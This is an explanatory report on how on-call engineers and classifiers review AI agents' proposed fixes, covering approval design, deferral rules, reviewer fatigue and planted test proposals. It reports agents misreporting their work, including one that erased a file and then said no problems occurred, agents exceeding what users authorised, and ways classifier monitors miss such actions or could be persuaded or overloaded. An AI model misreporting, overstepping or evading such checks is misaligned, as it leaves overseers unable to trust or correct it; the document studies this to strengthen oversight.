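Much of this delay disappears if the alert wakes the engineer while the agent is still investigating, because the engineer can record a guess before the agent's answer arrives. A slow-moving problem that isn't affecting customers also leaves time for a guess. In a total outage with a proposal already waiting, the extra step is hard to justify.

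An engineer's guess four minutes after waking may also be poor, and once they have written "leak", they might defend it against a better diagnosis. Someone who answers the same question every night could start typing "leak" without looking. Involving people earlier doesn't always help either, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study in which users helped plan an agent's work and still didn't trust it appropriately.

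### Keeping the readings apart from the agent's account

The message at 3:47 is the agent's own summary of its investigation. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much such summaries leave out by comparing coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real sessions. A report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

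When agents wrote reports after coding sessions, the reports on sessions that later needed human correction had as little detail as the others, so a reader can't use the amount of detail to spot trouble. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it did. This suggests that an agent's account can make its work look more orderly than it was, though proposals may differ from reports written afterward.

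Agents can also be unaware of their mistakes. In 68% of Zhong's cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves the agent's actions. Anthropic shows it what the user wrote and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's messages or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic didn't want the agent to talk the classifier into a bad decision, and results from outside can contain hostile instructions. When the company tried including both, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.

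This is only weak evidence about people. Anthropic doesn't say how large the drop was, and the published test set has 52 cases. It added the messages and the results at the same time, so the messages alone may not have caused the drop. And the classifier is a language model, which may react to persuasive text differently than an engineer would.

The larger problem is that the classifier only has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which it can often do without knowing why the agent proposed it. An on-call engineer has to decide whether the diagnosis is right, and needs the results for that because they include the memory graph and the release history. The equivalent for an engineer would be software that fetches a fixed set of graphs for each kind of alert directly from the monitoring system and places the agent's interpretation below them.

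Raw evidence takes more effort to read. In Hossain's experiment, the screen with the full log was the slowest to use and the most demanding. Of Salerno's respondents, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. As a middle option, Hossain and colleagues have separate software write the summary from recorded events and link each statement to the events behind it.

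That software can be wrong too. In their test of 120 violations, it missed seven and gave no verdict on another six. They call for an experiment that shows people deliberately false summaries to test whether anyone follows the links.

### Approving commands, plans, batches or rules

An engineer who approves a single command can see exactly what will run, but not always how it fits into the rest of the fix. The report.csv request passed every check that looked at one step. Requests for single commands also pile up, which tempts people to approve more than they have read. Codex's prompt for the one-word edit offered the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". That command can edit any file, so the user would be giving standing permission after seeing one harmless example.

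A plan shows the approver the whole approach while it is still easy to change. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, a far higher rate than for single commands, but the plans they approve may be only outlines. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 535 sessions in which an agent wrote both a task list and prose plans. Agreement between the two averaged 0.275 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agents tend to write the list early, from the user's request, and the prose later, after reading the code.

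An agent can also make errors within a step that looks fine in the plan. Grunde-McLaughlin's first study used Magentic-UI, a research system that lets users edit the agent's plan. According to *Magentic-UI* (2025), the agent must also ask before any action that is irreversible or potentially harmful. With both safeguards, people still got a wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts to compare the prices of an aquarium's tickets and passes. The most common error was that the agent estimated a child's price because it couldn't find one. Three of the six people affected noticed. The plan was reasonable and no step was dangerous, so neither reviewing the plan nor approving risky actions drew attention to the guess.

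Reviewing finished changes in a batch lets the approver see their real effects. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts or discards them. It also shows the agent the effect of each command, and in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted users less often than the usual arrangement, with the same 99% success rate. These results don't settle whether a tired approver would spot one bad change in a long list.

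Engineers could review settings changes this way, since software can prepare them without applying them. A restart takes effect as soon as it runs, so nobody can hold it back for review.

People can also approve whole categories in advance. In Yan's experiment, one group set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions individually. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but total time, including setting the rules, wasn't reliably lower. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions the group let through, 133 were approved by someone at a prompt.

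*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Salerno and colleagues report a study in which 48 people preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end. Checking during a task makes sense because an early mistake can spoil everything after it, but the participants' preference doesn't show that these checks catch more mistakes.

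During an incident, it probably makes most sense to approve a short plan with limits. On prod-api, the engineer could approve saving a copy of memory, restarting the service and measuring again after five minutes. If memory is still climbing, the agent has to stop and report instead of trying another fix under the same approval. The engineer makes only one decision, and the limit still works if they have missed a wrong diagnosis.

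### Rewriting the 3:47 request

The table compares Microsoft's message with a fuller version. The added details are invented, except for the downtime, which comes from another of the company's sample requests. They are based on the assumption that memory was at 42% before it began to climb.

| | Original | Rewritten | Support for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Restart the App Service | Restart prod-api in production, then measure again after five minutes and stop if memory is climbing | One experiment for exact details |
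| Expected effect | Not stated | Memory below 50% within five minutes and until morning | One experiment, with an uncertain gain |
| Harm | Not stated | 30 to 60 seconds of downtime for all customers, and the loss of waiting requests | Same experiment, indirectly |
| Undoing it | Not stated | Impossible, so save a copy of memory first (two minutes) | Incident reports, no test |
| Evidence for | Memory climbing since 1:30, no recent deployments, a restart worked on 15 January | The same facts, each linked to its graph or record | Experiments on cheap checking |
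| Evidence against | None | The climb began abruptly, and the service had been running for nine days | One small study |
| Not checked | Not stated | Changes to settings, neighbouring services | Same small study |
| Alternatives | None | Add memory, or wait until about 4:00, when memory runs out | Users' requests, no test |
| Track record | One past success | One restart tried, one success, cause never confirmed | No direct test |
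| Answers | Approve, Deny | Approve, refuse this restart, or refuse the diagnosis | Interviews, no test |

Unlike the original message, the rewritten request gives the engineer a reason to open the list of changed settings. An engineer who opens it will find the 1:25 change, reject the diagnosis and restore the old setting.

The new version is also much longer, and a person who has just woken up may read only the top. The action, the harm it could do and the unchecked sources should come first, above the buttons, with the rest one tap away. If the team has to cut something, it should start with the alternatives and the track record, because nobody has shown that either helps people catch a bad fix. If the same two unchecked sources appear every night, engineers will stop noticing the list, so the team should give the agent access to those sources or take them off.

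## Which proposals should reach a person at all?

A proposal should go to a person when the harm that person is likely to prevent outweighs the delay and distraction of asking. For most teams, that means sending people fewer proposals, mainly the ones that could do lasting damage. Teams should therefore choose their escalation rate deliberately. This is difficult because somebody has to sort the proposals first, and an agent is a poor judge of its own mistakes.

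### When asking is worth it

This problem is much older than AI agents. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studied pattern-recognition machines that may decline to answer. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Chow's rule is to decline when the expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for declining.

For an operations agent, declining means asking the engineer. Suppose a six-minute wait costs $6,000, as in the earlier example, and a faulty fix would cost $500,000. Under Chow's rule, the agent should ask whenever the chance that its fix is faulty exceeds 1.2%.

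That threshold assumes the engineer is always right and costs $6,000. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped this assumption and proposed learning to defer, in which the system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass on, based partly on how well the person does on each kind. In their example, a model is bad at spotting an unpigmented type of melanoma, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should keep those cases despite its low confidence. Similarly, an agent that is unsure about the billing service may gain nothing by waking an engineer who has never worked on it.

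In general form, the agent should ask when its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. For a proposed fix, this works out as

*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R* + cost of asking

where *p* is the chance that the fix is faulty, *L* the loss if it is, *q* the person's catch rate, *f* the share of sound fixes they refuse and *R* the cost of each wrong refusal. The earlier break-even calculation averaged over all of a team's proposals, whereas this one treats each proposal separately. The table assumes that the person refuses 6% of sound fixes, and that each refusal costs $30,000.

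| Loss from a faulty fix | Ask if the chance of a fault exceeds (catch rate 50%) | Ask if the chance of a fault exceeds (catch rate 13.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 29% | 91% |
| $500,000 | 3.1% | 11% |
| $5 million | 0.3% | 1.1% |

A team with poor reviewers should send them fewer requests, because each request prevents less harm. But the rule only covers whether the agent acts alone or with approval. If a type of fix could cost $5 million when faulty and the approver would miss most of the faulty ones, the team probably shouldn't let the agent propose it. Microsoft does this by blocking delete commands.

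Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows how to train a model together with the rule for when it defers to a person. If only accuracy matters, the best rule is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. The method also lets the penalty for asking vary by case, so a team could set a higher penalty for requests at 3 a.m. than for requests at noon.

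Training the model together with the rule that decides which cases go to a person lets the model specialise in cases the person handles badly. A team that buys a finished agent can't do this, and may not want to. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that such a model would be weakest on the cases meant for people, and would have to decide those too when nobody was available. This matters during incidents because on-call engineers sometimes sleep through pages.

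### A limited number of reviews

If one engineer is better than the agent and all her colleagues at everything, the basic rule sends her every case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that when people's time is limited, the best person for a case may not be the right one to assign. For example, a team might keep its only database expert free for database failures.

Alves and colleagues built DeCCaF, a method for assigning cases in fraud detection. One model estimates how likely each case is to be fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. DeCCaF then assigns the cases to minimize the total cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. The team can set these limits on the day, once it knows who is working. In tests on fraud alerts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

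The nine analysts on each team were simulated, though, and DeCCaF sorts a whole batch of alerts at once. Incidents arrive one at a time, so the decision to wake an engineer has to be made without knowing what else will happen that night.

The method also learns from past decisions that somebody has marked right or wrong, but the records have gaps because some decisions can't be checked. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* gives the example of a declined purchase, where nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Likewise, when an engineer refuses a restart, nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

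### Reviewers who tire

The discussion so far has assumed that a person's catch rate stays the same however many requests they get. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases it has sent to the person in a session. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse, so each case the system sends leaves less attention for later ones.

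FALCON's advantage depended on how fast people tired. On one set of images, its overall score (out of 100) was about one point above the best alternative when the person stayed accurate and five points above when accuracy fell quickly. One fatigue curve came from real mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The people in the tests were otherwise simulated, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation.

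A system could also watch for signs that a reviewer's performance is declining, without assuming the decline follows a particular curve. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) bases the decision to defer to a person on whether that person's recent answers were right. It cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. An on-call team would find this method hard to copy because it often learns late or never whether an approval was right.

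Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea to approving AI agents' actions. His test set has 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. A guard, made of fixed rules and a language model, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run without asking, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of judging an action correctly is

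max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

Load is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and *C* is the number they can handle before they start to tire. With *C* = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability falls to 60% by the 45th request and to 20% by the 65th, then stays there.

Turan then varied the threshold and counted how many of the dangerous actions went ahead.

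| Requests before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Escalation rate with the least missed danger | Danger missed at that rate | Danger missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that rarely escalates lets dangerous actions through without review, but one that escalates very often exhausts the reviewer before many of the dangerous actions arrive. The best rate is in between, so escalating more often can make a team less safe.

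Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, and he says the result follows from that assumption. He also labelled all 125 actions himself and chose many of them because they were hard to judge. When he had a language model label them while playing three kinds of reviewer, the three versions agreed only moderately. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe.

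His fresh reviewer is also far better than the people in the experiments. Even his exhausted reviewer, at 20%, does slightly better than Anthropic's testers early in their sessions, when they blocked about 17% of dangerous commands. If real approvers catch few dangerous commands to begin with and get only a little worse, extra requests do less damage than in his model. The case for asking less often then depends more on the harm caused by waiting.

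The formula also doesn't account for recovery. The team with 200 proposals a month gets six or seven a day, so if a night's sleep restored the reviewer completely, nobody would reach the 25th request. An engineer on call for a week would handle about 47 requests and, with no recovery, end the week at 56% reliability. Vance and colleagues found that attention to security warnings recovers only partly overnight, so the actual effect is probably between these two cases. At an escalation rate of 30%, the same engineer would get 14 requests in the week and stay below 25 with or without recovery.

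An attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer by deliberately driving up the number of requests.

### Sorting by harm and by how easily it can be undone

Few operations teams have the data to train a deferral model. They can sort actions into tiers instead, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's auto mode. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can review and undo them. A classifier checks everything else. An operations team could use more tiers.

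| Tier | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading logs and graphs | Acts |
| Small and easy to undo | Adding one more copy of a service | Acts and reports |
| Pre-approved | Restarting prod-api within set limits | Acts within the limits, otherwise asks |
| Serious or hard to undo | Giving someone access rights, restarting a service that holds unsaved orders | Asks |
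| Catastrophic | Deleting customer data | Has no permission |

The tier depends on the service as well as the command, since a restart that is harmless for one service loses orders on another.

Tiers work even when the chance of a fault is hard to estimate. In the earlier table, with a catch rate of 50%, a fix that could cost $5 million should go to a person if the chance of a fault exceeds 0.3%, so an agent that claims to be 99% sure would still have to ask. For a fix that could cost only $50,000, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is at least 29%. In both cases, a rough idea of the harm is enough to decide. The agent's estimate matters most in the middle tiers.

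The main weakness of tiers is that an action in a harmless-looking tier can do serious damage. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, tested Claude Code on operations tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or level of risk was not. Auto mode's classifier missed significantly more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported, partly because the agent made file edits that nothing checked. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were such edits. The agent often edited files when the command it expected to use wasn't available.

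For on-call teams, the equivalent is a settings change. These changes look small and are easy to reverse, but one of them, a network rule, cut off iLert's metrics service. A team should therefore assign tiers by what an action affects, and check what other ways the agent has to cause the same effect.

### Fixes approved in advance

People still decide whether to allow a pre-approved fix, but they do so only once and in the daytime. For prod-api, the team could let the agent restart the service when memory use passes 90%, provided it saves a copy of memory first and restarts no more than once in 24 hours.

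Suppose the real cause is the setting that someone changed at 1:25 a.m. The agent restarts the service at 3:47 without waking anyone. The alert returns soon after six, and the limit forces the agent to ask. The engineer now has better evidence than anyone had at 3:47, because the restart didn't fix the problem. The wrong diagnosis has led to one restart and a delay of a few hours.

Without that limit, the agent could restart the service every two or three hours for weeks. Broad permissions are risky for the same reason. When a user switches on auto mode, Anthropic suspends rules that allow any shell command or any Python program, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

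The number of successes needed to justify pre-approval depends on how much the fix could cost. If the approver catches half of the faulty fixes, the threshold for pre-approving a restart that could cost $50,000 is a 29% chance of a fault. A team can be 95% confident that the chance is below that after 9 successful restarts in a row, which takes about a month if the alert fires twice a week. For a fix that could cost $500,000, the threshold is 3.1%, and the same confidence takes about 95 successes in a row, or 11 months. A $5 million fix would need about 960, so a person should keep approving those.

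A past restart should count toward letting an agent restart a service without approval only if somebody checked the service afterward and the conditions were similar. For example, ninety-five successful restarts at night are weak evidence that a restart at noon will succeed.

### A budget for 200 proposals

A third policy is to set how many requests a person should get. Suppose the team decides on an average of one request per 12-hour shift, or 60 a month. The other 140 proposals run without approval.

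How well this works depends on how many of the 10 faulty proposals are among the 60. The table uses the ideal approver from the discussion of rare mistakes, with a sensitivity of 2 and equal weight on both kinds of error.

| Proposals sent to the approver | Faulty ones among them | Faulty proposals stopped | Faulty proposals carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 10 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 60, sorted perfectly | 10 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
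| 60, sorted well | 8 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 60, sorted poorly | 6 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 60, chosen at random | 3 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

If the sorting sends eight of the faulty proposals to the approver, the team carries out fewer bad fixes while asking for approval less than a third as often. The calculation leaves out fatigue, so this gain comes from the higher share of faulty proposals among the requests (13%, up from 5%). With poor sorting, the budget leads to more bad fixes.

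An approver who already takes faults very seriously gains less from the budget. If they treat a wrong approval as 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal and review all 200 fixes, they let 1.5 faulty ones through and refuse 31 sound ones. With the well-sorted budget, 2.5 faulty fixes go ahead and the approver refuses about 17 sound ones. By that weighting, the budget is slightly worse. But it saves 140 six-minute waits, or 14 hours, which could easily make it the better choice if customers were affected during those hours.

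A strict limit of one request per shift would be a mistake, because requests don't arrive evenly. If 60 requests fall at random across 60 shifts, about 22 of them will come in a shift that has already had one. With a limit of three per shift, only one or two of the 60 would go over. Real incidents cluster more, because one failure often sets off others, so more requests would exceed the limit.

The team also has to decide what happens to requests over the limit. A minor, reversible fix can run without approval, but a request from the serious tier should go to a second engineer, because the most dangerous actions still need a check on a busy night. The limit works better as a warning than as a strict cap. If the team keeps exceeding it, the threshold for escalation is too low or the service has a problem that nobody has fixed.

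### A model as the first reviewer

Another model could decide which proposals need a person's approval. Anthropic's classifier, for example, works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
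|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. The second stage removes nearly all needless blocks but more than doubles the number of overeager actions that get through. The 17% rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

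When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. It stops to ask a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so users get very few requests. During an outage, three blocked attempts might take longer than asking a person once, so an operations team would probably want the agent to ask sooner.

A team could also replace the second stage with an engineer. Each month, the filter would flag about 16 of the 190 sound proposals and 9 of the 10 faulty ones, at the first stage's rates. The engineer would get about 25 requests, more than a third of them faulty, which resembles the conditions under which people caught the most errors in experiments.

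But these rates come from coding, and an operations agent makes different mistakes. A classifier that checks mainly for authorisation, as Anthropic's does, would probably allow a restart of prod-api based on a wrong diagnosis. The August 2026 version blocked 89% of planted commands while testers blocked 13.6%, but those commands were also dangerous in themselves. Nobody has published comparable figures for wrong diagnoses.

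### When the agent is confidently wrong

If a person sees only the proposals that the agent rates as risky, the agent's confident mistakes will go through without review. An agent that overlooked the 1:25 settings change, for example, will expect a restart to work and rate it as low risk.

Turan's results show how weak a model's risk scores can be on hard cases. To catch every dangerous action, his guard had to escalate practically all of the safe ones too. A stronger model improved the scores only slightly. He deliberately picked difficult actions, so a guard would do better on a normal month of proposals, most of which are routine, but the team needs the guard for the hard cases.

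A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose five of the team's 10 faulty proposals are wrong because both models lack some information, such as a log of settings changes. If the reviewing model misses all five of those and 17% of the others, about six faulty proposals go ahead. If its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's, it would miss 17% of all 10, which is fewer than two.

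When Anthropic examined its classifier's misses, it found that in most of them the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" some work, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. An operations model could similarly treat approval of one restart as permission for later ones.

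Giving a classifier more information may help more than switching to a different model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that improvements to the classifier cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests with simulated attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The main change was to give the classifier facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, according to ITmedia's Japanese article *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*. The classifier then caught about half of the attacks it had been missing, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't the miss rate in normal use.

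The useful facts for an operations team would be recent settings changes, the services that depend on prod-api and the age of the last backup. Ordinary software can fetch these without asking the agent, and a fixed rule can act on them. For example, a rule could send any restart to a person if someone had changed the service's settings in the three hours before the alert. That would have caught the prod-api mistake however confident the agent was. Such rules cover only causes the team has already thought of, so they will always miss some faults.

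The team also needs a way to notice faulty proposals among the 140 that nobody reviews. Sending a random few to an engineer would find them slowly. If two of the 140 are faulty and the team samples 10 a month, a faulty one will turn up about once every seven months. Software can find more by checking what happened to the service after each of the 140 fixes. Memory that climbs again three hours after a restart is a sign that the proposal should have gone to a person.

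## How can a team find out whether its approvers are really checking?

The most direct way is to plant faulty proposals among the real ones and count how many the approvers reject. Airports test baggage screeners this way, adding pictures of guns and bombs to X-rays of real luggage. No operations team or vendor of incident agents appears to have published a trial with on-call engineers, so the method has to be adapted from airports and laboratory experiments. The approval log is a poor substitute, as the example of 200 monthly proposals showed.

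### Fifty approvals in a row

Suppose 5% of an agent's proposals are faulty and the approver never rejects a sound one. An approver who catches 14% of the faulty ones, about the rate of Anthropic's testers, rejects 0.7% of all proposals and has about a 70% chance (0.993^50) of approving 50 proposals without a rejection. For an approver who catches 90%, the chance is about 10% (0.955^50).

A team can't tell from 50 approvals in a row whether its agent is reliable or its approver is careless. If only 0.5% of proposals were faulty, an approver who catches 90% of faulty fixes would reject nothing in about 80% of runs of 50, usually because there was nothing to reject. With the poorer agent, whose proposals are faulty ten times as often, a careless approver would reject nothing in 70% of runs, and those runs would include about two faulty fixes on average.

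The problem is worst when a team uses the log to decide which fixes no longer need approval, as Microsoft advises for triggers that people consistently approve. Careless review makes a faulty agent more likely to qualify. If a team dropped approval after 50 straight approvals, an agent with faults in 5% of its proposals would have a 70% chance of qualifying under the careless approver and a 10% chance under the careful one.

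Developers who train agents on people's approvals could make the same mistake. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If someone half asleep approved a faulty restart, it would count as a good proposal in the training data.

### Rejections, seconds and clicks

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each request, how many they approve per hour and how often they overrule the agent. It also recommends slowing the agents down or adding people if reviewers can't handle the load. These numbers are easy to collect and can warn of overload, but they are a poor measure of how well anyone checks.

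The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether approvers are really checking. Suppose two approvers each review 200 proposals, 10 of them faulty. One catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 1% of the sound ones. The other catches one or two and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. Both reject about 11 proposals. A rejection target would make matters worse, since an approver could meet it by rejecting fixes at random. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log the reason for each override. These reasons would help distinguish the two approvers, but they cover only rejections, and most faulty fixes are approved.

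A very short decision time is evidence that an approver isn't checking, because nobody can read an unfamiliar proposal and compare it with a memory graph in two seconds. A long decision time is only weak evidence of checking, since the engineer may have been doing something else. Slower decisions aren't always better, either. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people decided faster when the screen was organised around consequences than when it showed a chronological log, and they approved no more unsafe requests. The team should start timing when the engineer opens the request, or it will mostly measure how long the engineer took to get to it.

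Software can record whether the approver opened the evidence, but not whether they understood it, and it will miss a graph that was already open on another screen. Becker and colleagues used an eye tracker to study people who had become better at finding rare targets, and found that they looked at items that were more promising, but not at a larger number of items. Similarly, an engineer who opens only the list of changed settings may check better than one who opens all three of the agent's links. Engineers who know that the team counts clicks may also open every link and approve as before.

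Outcomes are the best of these measures, but they miss delayed harm, and a useless fix looks successful when the problem ends by itself. They also depend more on the agent's quality than on the approver's, because most fixes would work even if nobody checked them.

A team can pick a random sample of approved fixes and have someone examine each one a week later, with plenty of time. This can reveal some of the bad fixes that approvers let through and might otherwise never learn about. People who check identity cards have a similar problem. According to *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, they find out when they wrongly reject someone, because the person can produce another document, but they may never learn that they accepted a fake.

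### Fake guns in real luggage

The airport method is called threat image projection. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales cite a 1964 discussion of using it with people who watched radar screens or inspected factory goods.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes how threat image projection works. Software adds a stored image of a weapon to the images of between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener suspects something and presses a button, the machine immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a screener who misses a planted image also gets a message, after a set time.

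Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also found more of the real items, and a score one standard deviation higher went with roughly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images, so the planted images were probably easier on average. An operations team should expect the same bias and treat its catch rate on plants as closer to an upper limit than to the true figure.

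Planted test cases can also show when people's attention drops. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners became worse at detecting planted images after ten minutes when the workload was high.

### Do plants make people more careful?

Planting targets may improve checking as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in displays, only one in ten of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards whether they had found it, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

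When the students had to look for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter was planted. A team that plants only fixes with wrong targets may therefore do little to help its engineers detect wrong diagnoses.

A further experiment suggested that the benefit came mainly from people believing that targets were more common, rather than from the feedback. It also suggested that a team loses nothing by announcing that plants exist. Feedback is still worth giving, because it tells an engineer what they overlooked.

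The benefit would probably be small on call. The 50 extra displays raised the share containing a T from 10% to 25%. A team with 200 proposals a month, 10 of them faulty, would have to plant about 53 faulty ones to reach the same share. Planting five would be more tolerable, but faulty proposals would then make up only 7% of what approvers see. The ideal approver from the discussion of rare mistakes (sensitivity of 2, both errors equally bad) would miss 61% of the faults instead of 68%, which would stop less than one more bad fix a month. At that rate, planted faults are useful mainly for measuring how well approvers check.

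### Drills and live shifts

The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" as one way to test human review, with reviewers given deliberately misleading information. Reid and colleagues suggest mixing known-bad outputs or replays of near misses into the approval requests. Both are recommendations, not trial results, so the scheme below is a proposal that nobody has tested on call.

A team should start with drills, in which engineers judge a set of proposals during the day on a copy of the system. The proposals can contain any fault, however dangerous, because the real system isn't at risk. The team can also include sound proposals, to measure how often engineers wrongly refuse a good fix as well as how often they catch a bad one. The airport in Buser's study couldn't measure false alarms, because its system counted them together with bags that screeners rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

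But drills measure what engineers can do when they expect faults, not what they do in the middle of the night. Reid and colleagues suggest having reviewers first judge past cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answers, then comparing those answers with what people catch under a normal load. Faults that engineers catch in a drill but miss on shift point to fatigue or haste, while faults they miss in both point to a lack of knowledge or evidence.

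Suppose at 2 p.m. the agent proposes restarting copy 3 of prod-api, where memory is at 94%. No customers are affected. The test software holds that proposal back and shows the engineer a proposal to restart copy 5 instead, where memory is at 40%. As soon as the engineer approves or refuses, the screen shows that this was a test, that nothing ran, and that copy 5 was healthy. The real proposal then appears.

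To keep a planted action from running, the team should keep it out of the agent's queue, so that pressing Approve sends an answer only to the test software. If the system issues temporary credentials for each approved action, it should never issue them for a plant. If the test software fails, the engineer should see the real proposal. An engineer who believes the plant could still run the command by hand, so plants shown during live incidents should propose only actions that would do little harm. The test results must also stay out of the agent's notes on past incidents, or the agent may learn, for example, that engineers refuse restarts.

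Airport screeners are told at once when a threat was planted, and engineers should be told just as quickly when a proposal was, because an engineer who believes something false about a live service may act on it or wake a colleague. If nobody answers within a couple of minutes, or the incident gets worse, the software should withdraw the planted proposal and show the real one. The team should count that as no answer instead of a miss. Buser and colleagues mention that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system says it contains no planted threat. The message to engineers should therefore add that nobody has checked the real proposal.

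**Making faults realistic.** In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when weapons were added to loose items in a tray and 8% when they were added to a bag. For incidents, the best source of planted faults is the agent's own past mistakes. A team can also change one detail of a genuine proposal, which keeps the wording and layout intact.

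A planted faulty fix has to conflict with the evidence, or an engineer who checks it will find nothing wrong. On a live service, the team can plant a restart of the wrong copy, since the real graph shows that the copy is healthy. It can't invent a slow neighbouring service without showing false data to everyone who uses those graphs. Tests that need invented evidence belong in drills, where the team can write logs to match. Before the team plants any fix, two engineers with plenty of time should agree that it is faulty and that the approver could find this out.

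### What thirty plants can show

Suppose the approvers catch 21 of 30 plants, or 70%. The 95% interval, the range of true catch rates that fits this result reasonably well, runs from about 52% to 83%. The table shows how the interval narrows if the team plants five a month and the approvers keep catching 70%.

| Plants | Caught | 95% interval | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% | 2 months |
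| 30 | 21 | 52% to 83% | 6 months |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 20 months |
| 300 | 210 | 65% to 75% | 5 years |

Thirty planted proposals are enough for some decisions. If approvers caught only 4 of 30, the interval would be 5% to 30%. That doesn't overlap with the first result's interval, so the team would know that its gate was weak. A rough catch rate is also enough for the earlier break-even calculation, which assumed that a six-minute wait costs $6,000 and 5% of proposals are faulty. At a catch rate of 52%, the gate pays for itself if a faulty fix costs at least $231,000, and at 83% if it costs at least $145,000. A team whose worst fixes could cost millions can conclude that the gate is worth keeping at either rate.

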